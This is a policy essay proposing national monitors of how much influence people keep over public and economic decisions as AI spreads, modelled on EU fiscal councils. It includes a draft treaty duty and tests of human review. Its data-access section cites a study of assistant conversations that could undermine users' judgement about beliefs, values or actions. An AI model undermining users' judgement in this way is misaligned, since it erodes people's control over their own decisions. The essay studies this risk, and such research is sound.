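Nobody seems to have proposed an international duty on states to create independent national monitors of human influence. Such a duty would depend on five conditions, each of which can be tested against the record of fiscal councils. There must be an agreed thing to measure, and governments must have a motive to ignore it. An international body must have the legal competence and leverage to impose the duty. The national monitors must have data, and publishing their findings must change someone's behavior.

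### Agreeing on what to measure

The EU had agreed to limit deficits to 3% of GDP and debt to 60% long before most fiscal councils existed, but no government has said how much influence its people should keep. Any measure of that influence would also involve value judgements, such as whether a patient who always follows an AI system's advice has lost control or is benefiting from good medical care.

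Still, several indicators are possible:

| Indicator | Who holds the data | What a change would show | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Statistics institutes | Workers receive a larger or smaller part of what the economy produces | That AI caused the change |
| Labour's share of tax revenue | Finance ministries | The state depends more or less on people's work | That the government serves people better or worse |
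| Share of public decisions made without human review | Public agencies and their suppliers | Officials have delegated more or fewer decisions | That the decisions got worse |
| Rate at which people overturn AI decisions | Agencies and companies that use AI | Reviewers intervene more or less often | That reviewers became more or less careful |
| Conversations in which AI undermines a user's judgement | AI companies | Users and assistants interact differently | That institutions respond less to people |

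Labour's share of income is the easiest indicator to obtain. Kulveit and colleagues put it at close to 60% in the United States. AI could cause it to fall, but so could weaker unions, higher rents or less competition between companies. The share could also stay high while people lost influence, if they were paid well to approve whatever an AI system recommended.

Labour's share of tax revenue is closer to the proposed mechanism, because it measures how much the state depends on workers. Suppose a country taxes labour income at 35% and all other income at 20%. If labour earns 60% of national income, taxes raise 29% of national income, and 72% of that revenue comes from labour. If labour's share of income falls to 40%, taxes raise only 26%, and 54% of the revenue comes from labour. A fiscal council could already calculate this, since losing revenue worth 3% of national income would matter to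 its long-term projections regardless of anyone's views on AI.

The share of decisions made without human review needs a more precise definition. Unless the monitor weights decisions by their consequences, an agency that automates a million parking permits and no child-protection cases would score worse than one that automates child-protection cases and no parking permits. A legal requirement for human review can also make the figure meaningless, because a decision counts as reviewed even if an official approves it in two seconds.

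The rate at which officials overturn AI decisions looks like a solution to that problem, but it is ambiguous. If officials never overturn a correct recommendation, then

override rate = AI error rate × share of errors that officials catch.

Take an office that receives 100,000 recommendations a year. Its override rate falls from 5% to 2%, and there are two possible reasons:

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if the AI improved | Year 2, if officials became careless |
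|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 6.25% | 2.5% | 6.25% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Override rate | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 1,250 | 500 | 4,250 |

The office's records would look the same in both versions of year 2. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests telling them apart by sending reviewers cases they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. With 200 such cases, an estimate that reviewers catch 80% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a fall to 32% would be easy to detect. The agency would have to withdraw the test cases before they affected anyone. A reader commented that the test covers only the mistakes its designers expect, and misses officials who see an error but fear being blamed for acting on it.

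There are good reasons to expect officials to become less careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having a human overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of automated systems weakens the skills oversight requires.

Moon and Boudreaux take a more formal approach. They call a group "decisive" if its members can settle an outcome together, and look at the smallest such groups. A five-person panel that decides by majority has ten of these, one for each possible set of three members. If AI systems take two seats, only one of the ten groups is all human. If they take a third, no all-human group can decide anything, and the three AI systems can decide alone. The panel's size and voting rule stay the same, so an ordinary description of the procedure would not show the change.

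The method works well for panels and committees with known rules, but it is harder to apply to a market or public opinion, where nobody can list the members. Moon and Boudreaux also point out that an AI system can gain power without a seat by choosing which options reach the people who decide. In the panel example, a system that screens out nine tenths of the applications could matter more than any of the five members.

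A monitor could not declare a breach, which is a large part of what fiscal councils do, because there is no agreed limit. But councils also test official claims, such as growth forecasts, and governments make testable claims about AI too. If a ministry says that an official properly reviews every benefit refusal, a monitor can check this without deciding how much automation is right. Political influence can also be measured over long periods. *Women's Political Empowerment* (Sundström, Paxton and colleagues, 2015) presents a global index for 1900 to 2012 without setting a correct level of influence.

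### A motive to look away

Fiscal councils respond to a measured optimism bias in official growth forecasts. Nobody has shown a similar bias in what governments report about AI and human influence. There is reason to doubt that one exists, since ministers would themselves lose power if AI systems took over the state, and voters who fear for their jobs give politicians a reason to pay attention.

But the benefits and harms of automation arrive at different times. A minister who replaces half of a department's caseworkers saves money before the next election. The loss of their expertise becomes apparent later, perhaps when a successor wants to change the system and finds nobody who can. Favouring the early savings resembles the impatience behind deficit bias. Governments also have an economic stake in good news about AI. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, found in *MPs call for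 public sector use of AI to be regulated* that the state's adoption of AI was mainly about economic performance and innovation, and that the process was opaque.

This makes a bias plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. Researchers could look for one by comparing what governments promised about human review and savings when they bought AI systems with the results. If the errors went in both directions, the case for an independent monitor would be weaker. Publishing the monitor's findings would also do little if citizens knowingly preferred automated services, just as a fiscal council's reports do little about debt that voters knowingly leave to the next generation.

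### Legal competence and leverage

The euro gave governments a direct interest in one another's debts. Competition gives them an interest in one another's restraint with AI, because a country that automates its companies or its army may put pressure on others to follow. But governments also have reason to treat a high degree of automation as an achievement, unlike a large deficit.

The EU based the AI Act largely on its power to regulate the single market. That power suits rules for products better than a duty to measure how much influence citizens have over their own state. Governments overcame a similar difficulty over budget rules by signing a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact. They could do the same here, although countries have been slow to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention.

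Even with a legal basis, the duty would not be backed by rescue loans, which persuaded governments to accept the fiscal one. It would also not bind the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are based. That would be a serious weakness in a treaty to control how companies develop AI, but it matters less for a duty to monitor how a country's own banks, courts and ministries use it. Governments have also accepted some watchdogs, such as productivity boards and prison inspectors, without much outside pressure. The record of fiscal councils suggests that weak pressure is enough to get an institution created in most countries, but not to secure its staff, its budget or a response from the government.

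### Data held by ministries and by foreign companies

Some fiscal councils struggle to get data even from their own country's ministries. A national monitor of AI-driven disempowerment would have a harder task because private companies, many of them abroad, hold much of the evidence.

*Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, to find out how often the assistant might undermine a user's judgement about beliefs, values or actions. The potential for this appeared to be increasing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the paper behind the analysis, connects such conversations to gradual disempowerment. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, and the AI system's influence distorts the values in the team's work, important work could drift away from human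 values before AI systems replace anybody.

No national authority could have repeated this study, because only the company had access to the conversations. The company also chose the definitions and decided to publish. A monitor that relied on such studies would depend on the goodwill of the industry it observed.

But a monitor could do much of its work without these data. A national law can oblige the public agencies, banks and hospitals that use AI systems in the country to keep records and share them. Researchers can also test a model directly. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is an automated evaluation of how well AI assistants support human agency, and it requires access to the assistant but not to its users' conversations. Such a test can compare models, but it cannot show how people use them.

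Public agencies are therefore the best place to start, though even there a right of access may not be enough, as Cyprus's fiscal council has found. An agency could not supply the figure if it had never recorded which decisions an AI system prepared, so agencies would have to keep those records before monitoring could begin.

### Whether publication would change anything

There is limited evidence that fiscal councils influence governments. A council may need pressure from others, as in Italy, where it came from the Commission and the bond market. Investors have no similar reason to punish a government for relying too much on AI, and may even reward it for cutting costs.

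Recent British experience is also discouraging. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of Parliament, found in September that people often do not know when AI affects their rights. The government had two months to respond, but according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), it missed the 14 November deadline and had not replied by 1 December. One late reply is weak evidence, but a new monitor would have less standing than a parliamentary committee and could be easier to ignore.

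The hardest objection to a national monitor comes from the disempowerment hypothesis itself. If competition forces companies and states to replace people, they may read the monitor's report, agree with it and continue replacing them, because any that stopped alone would lose. Duvenaud makes this point about world wars, which people can see coming and still fail to prevent.

Publication is more promising where competition matters less. A ministry gains no advantage over foreign rivals by pretending that its officials check decisions they only sign. Exposing the pretence could lead it to hire reviewers or to admit that the process is automatic, which would at least let parliament debate it. Governments sometimes correct specific defects quickly, as Spain did with some of its limits on AIReF's access to information. A general warning that people are losing influence would not identify a specific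 defect to correct. It might reach the public instead, and Jedlička argues that how people interpret a technology can lead to organised action. That effect is unpredictable, because an alarming report could produce useful reform or panic.

### A draft duty in five clauses

In Article 2 of Regulation 473/2013, the European Parliament and Council listed five safeguards for an independent body. A duty for monitors of human influence could keep that structure and fill some of the gaps that weakened the fiscal version:

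> Each party shall have an independent body that measures and publicly reports how far people retain influence over important decisions in public administration and the economy. National law shall guarantee:
>
> 1. a statute that sets out the body's tasks and gives it no power to approve, block or change public decisions;
> 2. freedom from instructions by the government, any other public body, or any company that develops, sells or uses AI systems;
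> 3. the right to publish at any time, and a duty on the government to answer each main finding publicly within two months;
> 4. members whom parliament appoints for their competence, by a public procedure, for a single term of at least six years, and may dismiss only for serious misconduct;
> 5. a separate multi-year budget, timely access to the records of public bodies and of companies that use AI to make decisions about people in the country, the right to test human review, and an independent evaluation every five years.

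The first clause answers an objection raised about Britain's fiscal watchdog. Merlo and Leung (2025), in *Is the Office for Budget Responsibility anti-democratic?*, argue that the way British politicians use the watchdog may shift power from elected politicians to unelected experts. The objection is especially strong here, because it would be strange to protect people's influence by giving more of it to a small expert body. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. Under this draft, parliament could set these levels and the monitor would only report whether the government met them.

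The second clause mentions companies explicitly, although the fiscal text already forbids instructions from "any other public or private body". A fiscal council faces little risk of pressure from private firms, but a monitor of AI might depend on them for data and computing power, and its employees might look to them for their next jobs. National laws would therefore also need rules on gifts, shareholdings and later employment.

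The two-month deadline comes from the 2024 directive on fiscal councils, and the protection from dismissal resembles that of data protection authorities. The draft leaves out the rule that allows fiscal councils to be functionally autonomous within a larger institution, but it doesn't forbid placing the monitor inside one. An audit office could house the monitor if the five guarantees applied to the monitor itself.

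The fifth clause is the most ambitious and the most likely to be narrowed in negotiations, because companies would object that their records contain trade secrets and personal data. The clause applies to a foreign developer only where the developer itself makes decisions about people in the country, so it would not have given a government access to Anthropic's conversations.

### One year's work for a median-sized body

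A median-sized council has about four analysts. With about ten working months each, they have 40 months to spend. One realistic plan for a first year would be:

| Task | Analyst-months |
|---|---|
| Calculate labour's share of income and of tax revenue from existing statistics | 4 |
| List the automated decisions at three large public agencies | 16 |
| Test human review at one of them | 8 |
| Survey outside experts | 5 |
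| Write the annual report, attend hearings and follow up on replies | 7 |

The times are rough guesses, and the second task could easily take longer if the agencies' records are poor. At the end of the year, the monitor would know what three agencies had automated and whether the reviewers at one of them caught mistakes. This would be a first measurement, so it couldn't show a trend. The monitor could say almost nothing about private companies, culture or what caused a change in wages.

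The expert survey could give a national monitor broader information at low cost. The project behind the women's empowerment index had almost ten staff at its institute but also relied on some 2,500 country experts. A national monitor could ask several dozen officials, judges, managers and union representatives the same questions each year. Their answers would be subjective, but a consistent shift among people in different institutions would be worth investigating.

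### What a wider board should add

A European board, or one that also had members from outside Europe, would be useful mainly for work that makes little sense to repeat in every country. It could write common definitions, so that a "decision without human review" meant the same thing in Portugal and Finland. It could also test the most widely used AI models once, perhaps using the independent evaluation capacity that the Commission's advisers want, and share the results.

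The board should also negotiate with the large AI companies. A company can more easily ignore a request from a six-person office in Malta than one from a body representing 27 countries. Even a yearly table of agreed, anonymised figures for each country would improve on studies that companies design for themselves.

The board's third job would be to defend the national monitors, as the UN's subcommittee on torture prevention does for prison inspectors. Every year it could publish each monitor's staff and budget, and list the monitor's requests for data that were refused. To do this credibly, it would need its own money and secretariat, which the European Fiscal Board lacks. It should not interfere with the monitors' verdicts, because fiscal councils resisted central coordination for good reasons.

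### A new body, an existing authority or a network

| | New body | New task for an existing authority | Voluntary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because it needs a law, members and staff | Faster, if its legal powers are sufficient | Fastest |
| Access to data | Depends on the new law | Can build on existing powers | Limited to what members can obtain |
| Reluctant governments | Bound if they accept the duty | Bound if they accept the duty | Can stay out |
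| Main weakness | No reputation and probably few staff | The task may get lost among others | No power to compel anyone |

A new body would be easy for the public to recognise, and it could concentrate on one subject. But governments would create it before anyone had agreed on the indicators, and appointing its members could take a long time, as it did in Slovenia.

Giving the job to an existing authority would save time. An audit office is probably the best candidate for monitoring public agencies, since it already examines their records and has no stake in promoting AI. A statistics institute could measure labour's share of income but would be less suited to criticising a ministry. Data protection authorities have stronger legal independence than the market surveillance authorities under the AI Act, but many say they are short of staff. If the work were divided among these bodies, nobody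 might feel responsible for all of it. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with parts of the AI problem and none coordinates them. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair called for a single regulator to monitor performance and enforce the rules. Such a regulator would have more power than the monitor in the draft, but it would also have some incentive to believe that its own enforcement was working.

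A voluntary network could begin with a few audit offices and universities that agree to use the same test of human review. The governments with the most to hide would stay out. This is a flaw, but in a first stage it would also give researchers countries to compare, whereas the fiscal duty applied to almost every country at once and left them with no comparison group. If the network also collected basic indicators in countries without a monitor, researchers could later check whether monitoring had made a difference. The comparison would be better than the fiscal one but still far from perfect, because countries that volunteered would differ from those that did not.

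The network is the most sensible first step, since the indicators are untested and a treaty would fix them too early. Its members could try the review test in several agencies for two or three years. If officials in different countries could repeat the test and get consistent results, governments could base a binding duty on it. If not, governments would find out before creating 27 institutions to apply it.

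### False reassurance

A weak monitor could be worse than none. In the office example, the override rate could fall while the number of wrong decisions more than tripled. A monitor that saw only the agency's records might report that people reviewed every case and that the AI system was making fewer mistakes. Parliament would then have an official reason to stop asking questions. The Commission took a similar risk under the Fiscal Compact when it relied on imperfectly protected councils to make up for weak national laws.

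The monitor could reduce this risk by starting every report with what it could not examine and who had refused to supply data. It should also avoid giving a single national score, because a minister could quote a good score and ignore the gaps in the evidence. If the monitor had tested only one of 40 agencies, it should name that agency in its main finding and state that the other 39 were untested.
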